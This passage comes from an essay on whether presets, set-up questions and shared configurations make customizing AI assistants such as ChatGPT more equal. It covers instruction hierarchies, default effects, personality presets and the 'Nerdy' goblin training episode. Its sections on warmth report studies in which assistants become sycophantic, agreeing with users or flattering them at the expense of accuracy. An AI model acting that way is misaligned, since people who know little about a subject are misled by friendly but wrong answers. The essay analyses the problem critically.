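# Presets, templates and shared configurations: do they make AI customization more equal?

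## How people change an AI assistant, and why skill matters

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. An assistant runs on a large language model, a system that developers train on vast amounts of text so that it can produce text itself. The default is how the assistant behaves if the user changes nothing, including how long its answers are, how warmly it addresses people, and which questions it treats as settled or open to dispute. Customization is a deliberate change that a user makes to the default and that lasts beyond one request. Some people customize by writing pages of instructions. Others pick a style from a menu, answer a few questions, or copy what somebody else has written.

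These easier routes save time. They also bear on an ethical problem, which is why people are interested in sharing them fairly.

### A default for people who disagree

Reasonable people disagree about what is good. They differ in how they weigh a duty to parents against a career, or religious teaching against personal choice, even after hearing each other's reasons. The developer of an assistant cannot wait for them to agree. When somebody asks whether to move an ageing father into a care home, the answer will put some considerations ahead of others, and even a careful survey of both sides depends on a judgment about which views deserve to be included. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and that greater intelligence does not settle which trade-offs to make.

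In *The power of personalized AI* (January 2025), OpenAI responds to users who dislike its choices. It describes ChatGPT as a tool that people can adapt to their needs within the limits of its usage policies. OpenAI argues that an assistant should respect differences of opinion, as democracy does, so one person's customized ChatGPT may, by design, respond very differently from another's. On this argument, some default has to exist and none suits everyone, but anyone who dislikes the default can change it, so the company that sets it imposes rather little on those who disagree.

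The statement's own illustrations are modest. A scientist wants something like a lab assistant, and a person caring for an elderly relative wants a supportive tone. Both concern manner, whereas the argument concerns opinion. (The settings that OpenAI had released that week did also accept any rules the user wanted to add.)

Customization is a remedy for a company's defaults only if people are able to use it. They must understand that somebody chose the default, know that a setting exists, have some idea of what to ask for instead, and put it into words that work. People differ in all of this because of schooling, language, time and confidence. If those who write well and have spare time get an assistant close to their own values, while everyone else lives with the company's, customization will mainly have helped people who already had an advantage.

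Customization would have limits even if all users were equally skilled. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length study led from Google DeepMind, argue that an assistant must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. They think its principles are best understood as the outcome of fair deliberation by a whole society. Individual settings cannot replace that deliberation, since what an assistant does for its user also affects other people. This argument leaves open how evenly people share the benefits of customization.

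### Which instruction wins

Most customization works by adding text to the model's input. A language model continues one long text, which ends with the user's latest message. The system prompt comes earlier in that text and tells the model how to behave. Custom instructions, which users write in free text, are added to this input in every conversation.

These pieces can conflict, so the model needs a ranking. OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, and released the latest version on 29 October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI writes the document and sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The October 2025 text, OpenAI's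 *Model Spec* (2025), defines five levels of authority, from the highest down:

- Root: fixed rules, mostly prohibitions, that nobody can override in any conversation.
- System: OpenAI's rules for a particular product or group of users, such as teenagers.
- Developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on the model, including the maker of a custom GPT (a named assistant built on ChatGPT).
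- User: the user's own instructions, along with defaults that only an explicit instruction can change.
- Guideline: defaults that context alone can change.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, an article in his AI newsletter, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with its predecessor and judged this hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

When instructions conflict, the model should collect all those that might apply and rank each one by the authority of its source. It should then drop any instruction that clashes with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-ranked one, and any replaced by a later one at the same level. Suppose a company builds a cookery helper and tells it to discuss only food. A user saves a standing instruction asking for blunt answers, then later asks for gentle ones. The helper should be gentle, because both instructions come from the user and the later one wins.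 It should still decline to talk about football, because the company, as the developer, outranks the user.

For disagreements about values, much depends on the boundary between user-level and guideline-level defaults. Tone and style are guideline-level defaults, so a hint is enough to change them. For example, a request for a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults. OpenAI wants only explicit instructions to override these, so that a change of factual stance stays visible to the person who asked for it. The October 2026 revision kept this arrangement but removed most of the detailed rules on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports OpenAI's reasoning that manner should follow each person's preferences, language and culture. However, someone who wants answers from a particular viewpoint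 has to ask for them, and the model should not infer this from what it thinks the person would like to hear.

This is a sensible guard against flattery, but it also makes customization less equal. A person who never opens the settings may still get a manner they like, because the model can pick up preferences from earlier conversations. A different viewpoint comes only to those who know they may ask for one, though they should need only one plain sentence to do so. Personal priorities fall between manner and viewpoint. In an example from the new version that Infobae describes, a model comparing job offers may apply a preference for predictable hours that the user mentioned earlier, provided it shows the assumption and lets the user correct it.

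In the 2025 text, OpenAI promises that customization in ChatGPT and its other consumer products will never override any principle above the guideline level. Read literally, this would stop a user's saved settings from overriding the objectivity principle, even though a request in the conversation could. The promise more likely binds OpenAI itself, since in 2026 the company described the same group of commitments as including a pledge never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose. Mowshowitz found these commitments unchanged in the new version, so the ambiguity remains.

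Users typically do not see the upper layers, and OpenAI acknowledges that they may not know system or developer messages exist. When an instruction fails, they therefore cannot easily tell whether they worded it poorly or a higher-level rule blocked it.

### The mechanisms in order of effort

The ways of customizing an assistant ask very different amounts of work from the person who uses them.

| Mechanism | What the user does | Who writes the instructions |
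|---|---|---|
| Preset | Picks a ready-made style or personality from a menu | The platform |
| Set-up questions | Answers questions that the system turns into instructions or a profile | The platform, using the user's answers |
| Ready-made custom assistant | Searches, compares and chooses | Another user, a company or a community |
| Shared configuration | Finds, judges and copies instructions, files or settings | Another user |
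| Custom instructions | Writes free text and revises it | The user |
| Building a custom assistant | Writes instructions, adds documents or tools, tests the result | The user |

ChatGPT's menu of personalities is an example of the first row, and the GPT Store, where people publish custom GPTs, is an example of the third. The order is only rough, because searching a long catalogue of ready-made assistants can take longer than writing two sentences, and a colleague or teacher who sets everything up leaves the user with almost nothing to do. Still, the methods in the table that take less work from the user fairly consistently use more of somebody else's wording.

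### What people find hard about writing instructions

The best-known study of this difficulty, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), is already dated. J.D. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues asked ten people with no expertise in prompting, the writing of instructions for a language model, to improve a chatbot that talks a cook through a recipe. The participants worked by trial and error and seldom tested a change systematically. Many gave up on an instruction after one failed conversation or trusted it after one success. They also wrote as they would to a person, expecting a plain request to be enough and hesitating to give the model sample replies to imitate, although samples often worked better.

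A study with ten participants and a GPT-3-generation model does not show how people fare now. Newer models handle loose wording far better. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, under the revised Model Spec, models should work out what people intend and value instead of following instructions literally. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully do this. Phrasing has probably become a smaller obstacle since 2023, but newer models help much less when someone doesn't know the setting exists or has never considered what a different assistant might be like.

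A larger study, *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024), used records of the online activity of thousands of people over the six months after ChatGPT's launch. Its statistical model assumes that people decide whether to use ChatGPT based on how useful they believe it is, and revise that belief with experience. The study used this model to estimate separately how much a person benefits from each use and how quickly they discover that benefit. People without any college education, non-white people and people with weaker English gained more from each use but were slower to discover the benefit. Men, younger people and workers in occupations more exposed to the technology gained more from each use and discovered the benefit faster.

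Slow learning can then reinforce itself. A person who underrates the tool stops using it, and so never gets the experience that would correct the mistake. Ma and colleagues call this the belief trap. In their simulations, slow learners were considerably more likely to fall into it, and training programmes lowered the risk.

The researchers inferred benefit from patterns of use rather than observing it directly. They also studied whether people used ChatGPT at all, in a period that ended before OpenAI introduced custom instructions in July 2023. Extending the result to customization is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one. Someone who saves one instruction, notices no difference and concludes that the feature does nothing is much like the user who gave up on ChatGPT after a single poor answer.

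Other studies also conflict on whether AI widens or narrows differences between people. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which workers with less expertise gained more from ChatGPT, and other work in which differences in performance grew. They suggest that the experimental setting explains part of the conflict, because many experiments require participants to use a given tool on a given task. These participants do not have to discover the tool, and discovery is the stage at which less advantaged groups fell behind in Ma and colleagues' data.

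Professionals also spend time acquiring this knowledge. In 2023, Sun, Jang and colleagues interviewed 18 people in creative work for *Generative AI in the Wild* (2024). The participants compared tools and developed their own prompting methods through continual experiment. Because the researchers interviewed only active users, the study gives an idea of what learning requires of those who persist, but not of how many people drop out.

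### Why defaults hold even when changing them is easy

Many people would probably keep the default even if changing it took no skill. In *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants and found that making an option the default shifted choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations on average. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person given the option as a default ended up further towards it than about three quarters of those who were not. The effect varied widely, and was stronger in consumer choices and weaker in environmental ones.

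None of these studies were about AI assistants, where defaults may have a weaker effect. Many well-known default decisions, such as whether to register as an organ donor, come up once and are then easy to forget. Someone who uses an assistant every day encounters its default behavior each time, and may get irritated enough to look for the settings.

Jachimowicz and colleagues give three reasons why people keep defaults. Keeping the default takes less effort, people may read it as a recommendation from whoever set it, and they may treat it as something they already have, so that giving it up feels like a loss. Defaults worked better in the studies where the second or third reason applied. Presets and set-up questions mainly reduce the effort of changing the default. A user who assumes that OpenAI's experts chose the best behaviour still has a reason to keep it, even when changing it is easy.

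Low take-up is therefore ambiguous evidence. Some people keep the default because they like it or trust it. Others keep it because they never learned they could change it, and the remedy has clearly failed only for them.

### Reach, fit, range and supply

Four questions help to judge any mechanism that promises to make customization easier.

Reach is how many people use a preset, template or shared configuration, and whether less-skilled users are among them. A large number of users is little evidence by itself that customization has become more equal, since they may all be people who would have managed without help.

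Fit is how much closer the assistant comes to what the user wants. It is harder to establish than reach. A platform can count clicks on a menu, but it cannot tell from a click whether the chosen style served the person better than the default.

Range is the set of differences a person can choose, which may cover only tone or also values, priorities and judgments. The political philosopher Joseph Raz gave the classic argument for why range matters in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz argues that autonomy means being part author of one's own life, and that this requires an adequate range of options. Whether the range is adequate depends on the variety of the options, not their number. A buyer choosing among hundreds of identical houses has less choice than one choosing between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs. Raz also imagines a man trapped for life in a pit, with enough food,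 who makes decisions all day but only about trivial things, such as when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear.

By this standard, a menu of twenty tones of voice might offer less than a choice between two assistants that weigh family and career differently. Raz was writing about whole lives, and no one's autonomy depends on a settings page, but his test applies more strongly the more people consult assistants on serious matters. Gabriel and colleagues expect that people may turn to assistants when making long-term plans or choosing life goals. Raz also held that autonomy has value only in the pursuit of what is good, so his test does not count against every restriction. A root-level rule against helping to build weapons, for example, removes no option that he would have wanted to protect.

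People disagree about where tone ends and values begin. The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec cut back its passages on loving humanity and being curious, which had been whole sections at user level. OpenAI described the change as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity was never a matter of style.

Supply means who writes, ranks, changes and withdraws the options. Companies can change both the defaults and the models underneath them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 22 January 2026 the company made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through the system prompt, and that on 10 February it made the model's responses more measured. On 13 February it retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. People who had tuned instructions to one of those models then had to test them on another. The default can also depend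 on what a person pays. Releasebot, a site that copies software companies' announcements, lists in its *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* a change of 29 October 2026 that made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on the free and cheapest plans. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans did not change.

### Raising the floor and closing the gap

"More equal" can mean that less-skilled users are better off than they were, or that they are closer to skilled users. A preset, template or shared configuration may achieve one without the other.

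| | Skilled users | Less-skilled users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| After a simple menu | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| After an editable template | 75 | 40 | 35 |

The menu adds little for skilled users, who could already write something as good, but a great deal for less-skilled users. The template helps everybody, but it widens the gap because skilled users know how to rework it and gain 15 points, while the others gain 10. In general, the gap shrinks only when less-skilled users gain more than skilled ones, or lose less. If skilled users fell from 60 points to 45 and the others stayed at 30, the gap would halve but nobody would benefit.

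Whether the minimum quality users get or the gap between them matters more depends on the use. Someone who wants recipes in plain language isn't harmed when other people get better ones, so the minimum matters more. Applicants for the same job compete, so a wider gap can leave a less-skilled applicant worse off even with a better assistant. Both matter when customization is offered as a remedy, as in OpenAI's reply to people who disagree with its default. The remedy has to work for them in absolute terms, and it loses much of its democratic appeal if it works far better for articulate people.

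A mechanism helps only the people who use it, so it can widen the gap between skilled and less-skilled people even if it helps each less-skilled user more. For example, with the same starting averages of 30 for less-skilled people and 60 for skilled people, a mechanism might add 20 points for each less-skilled user and 10 for each skilled one. If a quarter of the less-skilled people and four fifths of the skilled people use it, the averages rise to 35 and 68, and the gap grows from 30 points to 33. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern among people without a college education, who gained more from each use of ChatGPT but were slower to discover this.

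## ChatGPT's menu of personalities

A preset requires less of the user than any other kind of customization. In ChatGPT, a person opens the settings, goes to "Personalization" and picks a style from the list under "Base style and tone". Presets should therefore be the most likely way to bring customization to people who would never write their own instructions, provided that they open the list and the styles differ in ways they care about.

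### From five options to eight, then seven

OpenAI introduced the menu on 7 August 2025, the day it released its GPT-5 model. The *ChatGPT release notes* describe five options: "Default" (clear and neutral), "Cynic" (sarcastic but practical), "Robot" (precise and emotionless), "Listener" (warm and laid-back) and "Nerd" (playful and curious). None of them affected spoken conversations.

Many users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) suggests that OpenAI's later tone settings grew out of the outcry over this change. The menu already had a warm option, "Listener", but eight days after launching the menu, OpenAI made the default warmer too, adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question". The company seems not to have expected the people who missed GPT-4o's manner to find "Listener"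 and be content with it.

The menu grew to eight options on 12 November 2025, with GPT-5.1. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) listed five new names, but Arora (2025) noted in Techlusive that two of them were old options renamed, with "Listener" becoming "Friendly" and "Robot" becoming "Efficient". Five days earlier, OpenAI had also made a new choice of preset apply to existing conversations, where previously it had applied only to new ones.

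On 19 December 2025 OpenAI added finer controls that let users ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, headings and lists, and emoji, or leave each at its default. It withdrew the "Nerdy" preset on 17 March 2026. The release notes list no further changes to the presets up to 30 October 2026, which leaves seven options.

| August 2025 | November 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | Default |
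| Listener | Friendly | Friendly |
| Robot | Efficient | Efficient |
| Cynic | Cynical | Cynical |
| Nerd | Nerdy | Withdrawn |
| – | Professional | Professional |
| – | Candid | Candid |
| – | Quirky | Quirky |

### Instructions backed by training

When a user picks a preset, OpenAI adds its own passage to the system prompt. Six weeks after withdrawing the "Nerdy" preset, OpenAI published much of that preset's passage in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). In the passage, OpenAI told the model to be a "playful and wise AI mentor", to promote critical thinking and the scientific method, and to handle weighty subjects without taking itself too seriously. Users who chose "Nerdy" from the menu had seen a short description instead of these instructions.

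A passage like this works only as well as the model follows it, so OpenAI also trains its models to follow personality instructions. Part of that training is reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers to the same problem, a scoring signal rates each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For "Nerdy", OpenAI used a signal designed to reward that style.

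OpenAI has described a similar progression for study mode, which guides students towards an answer instead of giving it. When the company released it in July 2025, study mode ran on system instructions alone and behaved inconsistently. OpenAI planned to train the behavior into its main models once it had learned what worked.

Training makes a preset harder to copy than it looks. A user who liked "Nerdy" can paste the published passage into their custom instructions, but the passage is incomplete, and a later model has not had the same training. The result will probably resemble the old preset, though nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell how closely.

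A preset also has a limited effect. OpenAI explains on its help page that a saved memory can override a personality's style and that instructions in the conversation can obscure it. The style also doesn't extend to texts such as email drafts and résumés, which follow the user's request and the context. A person who mostly wants help with letters may therefore notice the preset only in ChatGPT's remarks around the letter.

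### One question, several answers

OpenAI says on the same help page that a personality "only guides how ChatGPT communicates" and doesn't change its abilities or safety rules. The page also gives sample answers to nine questions in each of the seven styles, so readers can check the claim against OpenAI's own examples.

In one question, a user whose message was read an hour ago asks whether they are overthinking the lack of a reply. The "Efficient" answer is that the user is assuming intent and cannot conclude anything without more data. The "Friendly" answer is that they probably are overthinking, that this is not a moral failing, and that they should put the thought aside if they can. The "Candid" answer is also "probably", followed by a rule to treat silence as unknown rather than as bad news and an instruction to go and do something else.

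All three responses assume that an hour without a reply means little, but they would affect an anxious person differently. "Friendly" and "Candid" both offer reassurance, and "Candid" adds a rule the person can use next time. "Efficient" corrects the reasoning but does not ease the worry.

The advice changes more in the answers to a second question, from a person about to give a big presentation. The "Default" answer recommends a slow breath, eye contact, a smile and a pause. The "Cynical" answer mocks the speaker's slides and mentions their zipper, but its practical advice is again to slow down and breathe. The "Efficient" answer doesn't address nerves and recommends choosing one core message and repeating it at the beginning, middle and end. In this pair of samples, the advice differs more from the default in the plainest style than in the one with the most striking tone.

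A style can also add factual claims. When asked whether ants farm fungi, ChatGPT answers yes in all seven samples, but only the "Quirky" one adds that ants already did this when dinosaurs were alive. That claim came with the storytelling, and a reader would have to check it.

OpenAI chose these samples, one per style, to show off the styles. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the advice on presentations might vary as much between two "Efficient" answers as between "Efficient" and "Default". To separate a preset's effect from chance, one would need many answers to each question.

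The preset descriptions are firmer evidence because they show what OpenAI is aiming for. OpenAI presents "Friendly" as a sounding board that sets out trade-offs and helps users reach their own decisions, and "Candid" as a source of gut checks that points out risks and gaps. Someone thinking of leaving a secure job to open a café should get questions and likely outcomes from "Friendly" and something closer to a verdict from "Candid". People disagree about how far an adviser should press their own view, and the menu lets users take a side.

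OpenAI makes a broader claim to developers. *Shaping your agent’s personality*, its guide for people who build agents (programs that carry out tasks) on its models, likens personality instructions to ChatGPT's presets. It says that such instructions help control "verbosity, structure, and decision-making style". Decision-making style goes beyond communication, though an agent that acts for its user has more decisions to make than a chatbot does.

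So "Candid" can change the substance of advice, and "Cynical" probably changes it less. But the presets change how ChatGPT helps a person think, and none specifies what matters in life. If the café owner has elderly parents to support, no preset makes ChatGPT give that duty more or less weight. "Nerdy" came closest to favoring particular values, since it instructed ChatGPT to promote science and critical thinking, and OpenAI has withdrawn it. This is consistent with the 2025 Model Spec's promise that customization in ChatGPT will not override principles above the level of tone and style.

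The finer controls add many choices but little variety. Four characteristics with three settings each give 81 combinations, or 567 across the seven base styles. Most of these are like Raz's identical houses, differing in how many emoji and headings the user sees.

### Does warmth change what the assistant tells people?

Warmth is the setting most likely to affect more than tone, because the kind thing to say is not always accurate. A warm assistant may agree with users or praise them at the expense of accuracy, a fault researchers call sycophancy.

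*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that the warmer models were also more sycophantic. The researchers trained them on existing answers rewritten to sound warmer. The rewriting instructions called for caring language, validation of the user's feelings and the tone of a trusted friend, but required every factual detail to stay the same. The models became less accurate even though their training examples were accurate. One possible explanation is that a model that learns to sound like a close friend also picks up a friend's reluctance to contradict, and applies it to questions the examples never covered.

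OpenAI, by contrast, found no increase in sycophancy on its internal tests when it made GPT-5's default personality warmer in August 2025, though it called warmth without sycophancy an unsolved research problem. The change was small by design, which may be why it did no measurable harm. OpenAI defined sycophancy in its note on the change as excessive flattery that can feel insincere. A test built on that definition could miss an assistant that quietly accepts a user's mistaken belief about a medicine, because accepting the belief isn't flattery.

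Other experiments change only the model's instructions, as selecting a preset does. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four versions of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers instructed one version to put accuracy and independent judgment first and another to put agreement and validation first, even against the facts. They gave a third no persona. They tested the versions on published benchmarks, then had people discuss opinions with them and use them for help with writing. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) also used system prompts to produce several kinds of sycophancy. Its comparison prompt told the model not to soften corrections to please people and to hold its position under pressure if it believed itself correct.

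These two studies treat agreement as something a few sentences of persona text can increase or decrease. However, their prompts explicitly call for agreement. *Gotta Catch them all* also instructed the model to respond exactly as each persona would, whereas the description of "Friendly" mentions only warmth and light wit.

A fourth experiment has the same weakness to a greater degree. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) found that describing a personality to a model affects its abilities as well as its manner. But some of the descriptions included instructions to be extremely unintelligent, unanalytical and dishonest, so a model that did worse on a test of ability or honesty may simply have been following them.

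None of the four experiments tested ChatGPT's presets. Together, they make it unsafe to assume that tone doesn't affect substance, but the size of the effect in "Friendly" or "Candid" is unknown. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by asking each preset the same questions many times, including some that contain a mistaken belief, and counting how often ChatGPT corrects the mistake.

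People who choose from a menu pick what they like, and some will like being agreed with. A preset that trades accuracy for warmth would do the most harm to people who turn to ChatGPT because they know little about a subject, since they often can't tell, as an expert can, when a friendly answer is wrong.

### How many people choose a preset

The best figure on how widely presets are used comes from the investigation of "Nerdy", which OpenAI reported accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses. The share of users could be higher or lower than one in forty, because heavy users receive more responses than light ones.

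Suppose 1,000 people use ChatGPT, and those without "Nerdy" receive ten responses a day each. If ten people use "Nerdy" and receive 25 responses a day each, they make up 1% of users but receive about 2.5% of all responses. If 50 people use it and receive only five each, they make up 5% of users and still receive about 2.5% of responses. Enthusiasts who explore the settings probably use ChatGPT more than average, which would put the share of users below 2.5%, but this is a guess because OpenAI hasn't described the group.

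The figure also covers only one preset, "Nerdy". There's no reason to think it was as popular as "Friendly" or "Professional", so multiplying the figure by the seven alternatives to the default that existed before the withdrawal, which gives 17.5% of responses, wouldn't reliably estimate total preset use. OpenAI's release notes and help page don't include that total or a breakdown by age, education or language.

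Kim Komando, who gives technology advice to a general audience, wrote in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (October 2026) that most people had never opened the tone settings. Her impression is plausible, but she offers no figures to support it.

OpenAI has made ChatGPT's personalities easier to discover. In December 2025, Arora reported that many ChatGPT users in India were seeing a pop-up on the website that invited them to try a new personality. Unlike a menu in the settings, which people have to look for, the pop-up reaches users who don't know that the setting exists, and they also learn from it that the default is one style among several. Ma and colleagues' findings suggest that these users would otherwise fall behind.

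### What a menu can do, and for how many

A simple model shows why the share of users who choose a preset matters more than the number of presets. In this model, people's preferences about one feature of an assistant are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For warmth, 0 might be a machine-like manner and 1 a very affectionate one. A user's distance is the gap between their preferred point and their assistant's position.

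With a single default at 0.5, distances range from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25. Suppose there are instead seven evenly spaced options, each in the middle of one seventh of the line. If everyone takes the nearest, nobody is more than 1/14 away from an option, and the average distance is 1/28, or about 0.036. In general, *n* options leave an average distance of 1/(4*n*). The fourth option is still at 0.5, so this is an idealized version of the present menu, which has a default and six alternatives.

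Few people may choose, however. If a share *a* of users take their nearest option and the rest stay with the default, the average distance is

*a* × 1/28 + (1 − *a*) × 1/4.

If 10% of users choose a style, the average distance is about 0.229. That is a reduction of less than 9%, compared with 86% if everyone chose. Adding more styles would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would only lower the average to 0.225. Raising take-up to 20% would lower it to 0.207.

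The calculation so far treats the 10% who choose as a random sample, but people annoyed by the default have more reason to open the settings. If the 10% are the people at the two ends of the line, the average falls to 0.207, the same as if a random 20% had chosen. Low take-up is therefore less worrying if the people who open the menu are mostly those annoyed by the default, rather than those with the most skill and confidence.

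A second line, for values, shows the effect of range. An assistant at 0 always puts personal freedom first, and one at 1 always puts duty to family first. People are again spread evenly between them. If all seven presets lie at 0.5, the average distance on values stays at 0.25, even if every user opens the menu and finds exactly the right tone.

Real preferences aren't evenly spread. The model also assumes that people can recognise the option closest to what they want, which sample answers like OpenAI's make easier. It treats any move towards a user's preference as a gain, but research on sycophancy gives a reason to doubt that for warmth.

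### How "Nerdy" reached people who had not chosen it

In the model, each person's choice affects only that person. The history of "Nerdy" shows that this can fail.

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI reviewed its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen ChatGPT mention goblins a few times asked for the word to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not alarm OpenAI at the time.

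Mentions of goblins and other creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. A second analysis found that the "Nerdy" preset produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was roughly 78 times as frequent per response with the preset as without it.

The system prompt partly explained this, since it asked for playful language. OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit and compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the signal meant to reward a nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. This percentage doesn't measure the size of the bias, but even a small advantage can create a habit through reinforcement learning if it recurs often enough.

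OpenAI applied this reward only when the "Nerdy" prompt was present, but as mentions of goblins rose during training with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For instance, if mentions doubled from 100 to 200 per thousand answers with the prompt, they might double from one to two without it. They remained far rarer without the prompt, but nearly all of ChatGPT's users use it that way.

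OpenAI attributes the creature words to a feedback loop. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards contained these words, so the model used them more often. OpenAI then reused some of the model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The examples did not separate "Nerdy" from everything else, and the next model became even more likely to use the words. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

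OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never had a "Nerdy" preset, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. So OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction forbade any mention of such creatures unless it was clearly relevant to the user's query.

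Stray mentions of goblins are harmless and were easy to count. A tendency to agree with users could in principle spread by the same route, if the reward for a friendly style also happened to favor answers that agree. OpenAI has not reported this happening. But no single word marks undue agreement, so the company would have found it harder to notice, and people who had deliberately kept the default could not have known that a preset they hadn't chosen had changed it.

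### Who decides what stays on the menu

OpenAI removed "Nerdy" on 17 March 2026, including for people who had already chosen it. In its release notes, it said that it was simplifying the options and improving response quality. It published its account of the goblins on 29 April. OpenAI never says outright that the goblins caused the withdrawal, though the timing suggests that they contributed.

OpenAI moved these users to the default rather than to the nearest remaining style. As a rough illustration, suppose the option at one end of the line in the distance model disappears. The people who used it were on average 0.036 from their ideal. They would be 0.143 away at the neighbouring option and 0.429 away at the default, three times as far as at the neighbour. They could still pick the neighbour themselves, which for "Nerdy" might be "Quirky", but they would have to notice the change and go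 back to the menu.

OpenAI's account of the goblins ends with a command that lets programmers start Codex without the goblin ban. The command is a joke, but only people who know how to run several lines of code in a terminal can use it. OpenAI gave users of the ChatGPT menu no similar switch to restore the personality they had picked.

A preset can also change while keeping its name, because the underlying model changes. Someone who selected "Candid" in November 2025 and never changed it would have used it with GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.5, 5.6 and GPT-6 by October 2026. In some ways this benefits people who would never tune instructions themselves, because OpenAI can adjust a preset's wording for each new model, but it also means that preset users depend on OpenAI's judgment of what "Candid" should mean.

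A larger change is due in December 2026, when OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT's ordinary chat with Work, its mode for longer tasks. TechRadar's *‘So many of us DON'T want this!’* quotes a user in the early trial who complained that the personality they had worked hard to craft was "completely gone". The trial covers a small group of subscribers to the expensive Pro plan, and it is unclear whether this user had relied on a preset, custom instructions or both. For now, people in the trial can restore something like the old personality by selecting "Latest" in the list of models, if they know about that option.

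## Questions that set up an assistant for its user

None of ChatGPT's presets covers values, such as how much weight a duty to parents should carry, but a company could ask users about these during set-up. Someone who would never write a paragraph of instructions can rate the importance of honouring their parents on a scale, and an assistant could use that rating when the person asks about a care home. Set-up questions can therefore let users adjust an assistant in more ways than presets do, with only a little more effort. Whether they do depends on what the company asks and how the system uses the answers.

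### From an answer to a different reply

In January 2025 OpenAI turned its custom instructions page into a short form called "Customize ChatGPT". According to Neowin's *Users report a revamped "Custom Instructions" interface on the ChatGPT web app*, the form had four fields: the user's name, their occupation, the traits ChatGPT should have, and anything else it should know. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new customization options are exactly what I've been waiting for* identifies name and occupation as the new fields. Users reached the form through a menu behind their account icon, so it did little for people who never look there. At launch OpenAI also did not offer the form in the European Union, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Switzerland.

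OpenAI suggested traits that a user could add with a click, such as "Witty", "Opinionated" and "Poetic". TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting powerful new custom personalities* describes early screenshots that include "Skeptical" and "Forward thinking". A suggested word saves the user from writing, but it can be interpreted in different ways. "Skeptical" could lead ChatGPT to question a business plan, a news report or a religious belief, and the user may have wanted only one of these.

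Google's Gemini assistant has a comparable feature called "personal context", where users share information about themselves. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, mention it alongside ChatGPT's custom instructions. They also publish every step of a longer process, which they built for a trial at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. They told participants that the trial's assistant did not reflect how commercial systems work, but it shows in detail how an answer can become behaviour:

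1. **Question.** The survey includes a list of values to rate from 0 to 8. One is "conformity", which the survey explains as including obedience, politeness and honouring parents and elders.
2. **Answer.** A participant picks a number, say 7.
3. **Written profile.** A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrites all the answers as short sentences in plain English. The researchers told it to replace numbers with phrases, so that 4 out of 5 for concentration becomes "often stays on task". They also told it not to guess at sensitive attributes.
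4. **System prompt.** The researchers place the profile in the system prompt, with rules for using it. The model should draw only on relevant details and should work them in quietly. To someone who likes quiet places, it should recommend the library as a quiet spot to study, without mentioning that it knows about the preference.

People who write poorly have much to gain from this process, since it turns their ticked boxes and ratings into fluent instructions. The researchers also told Gemini to translate answers in other languages into English. But the rewriting loses detail: ratings of 6 and 8 might both become "thinks it very important to honour parents", although the two people could want different advice.

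### What the questions leave out

Two people who give the same answers get the same instructions, however much they differ in other ways. Suppose two nurses fill in OpenAI's form and both choose "encouraging". One believes that a grown child should look after an ailing parent at home, and the other believes that no parent should expect this. Their assistants will be identical unless they raise the subject in the last field, which accepts anything. But users have to decide for themselves what to write there, which takes the same knowledge and confidence as writing custom instructions.

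OpenAI's form and the DeepMind survey differ in which subjects they cover and in whether users describe themselves or the assistant they want.

| | OpenAI's form, January 2025 | DeepMind's survey, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Perhaps a minute or two | 26 minutes (median) |
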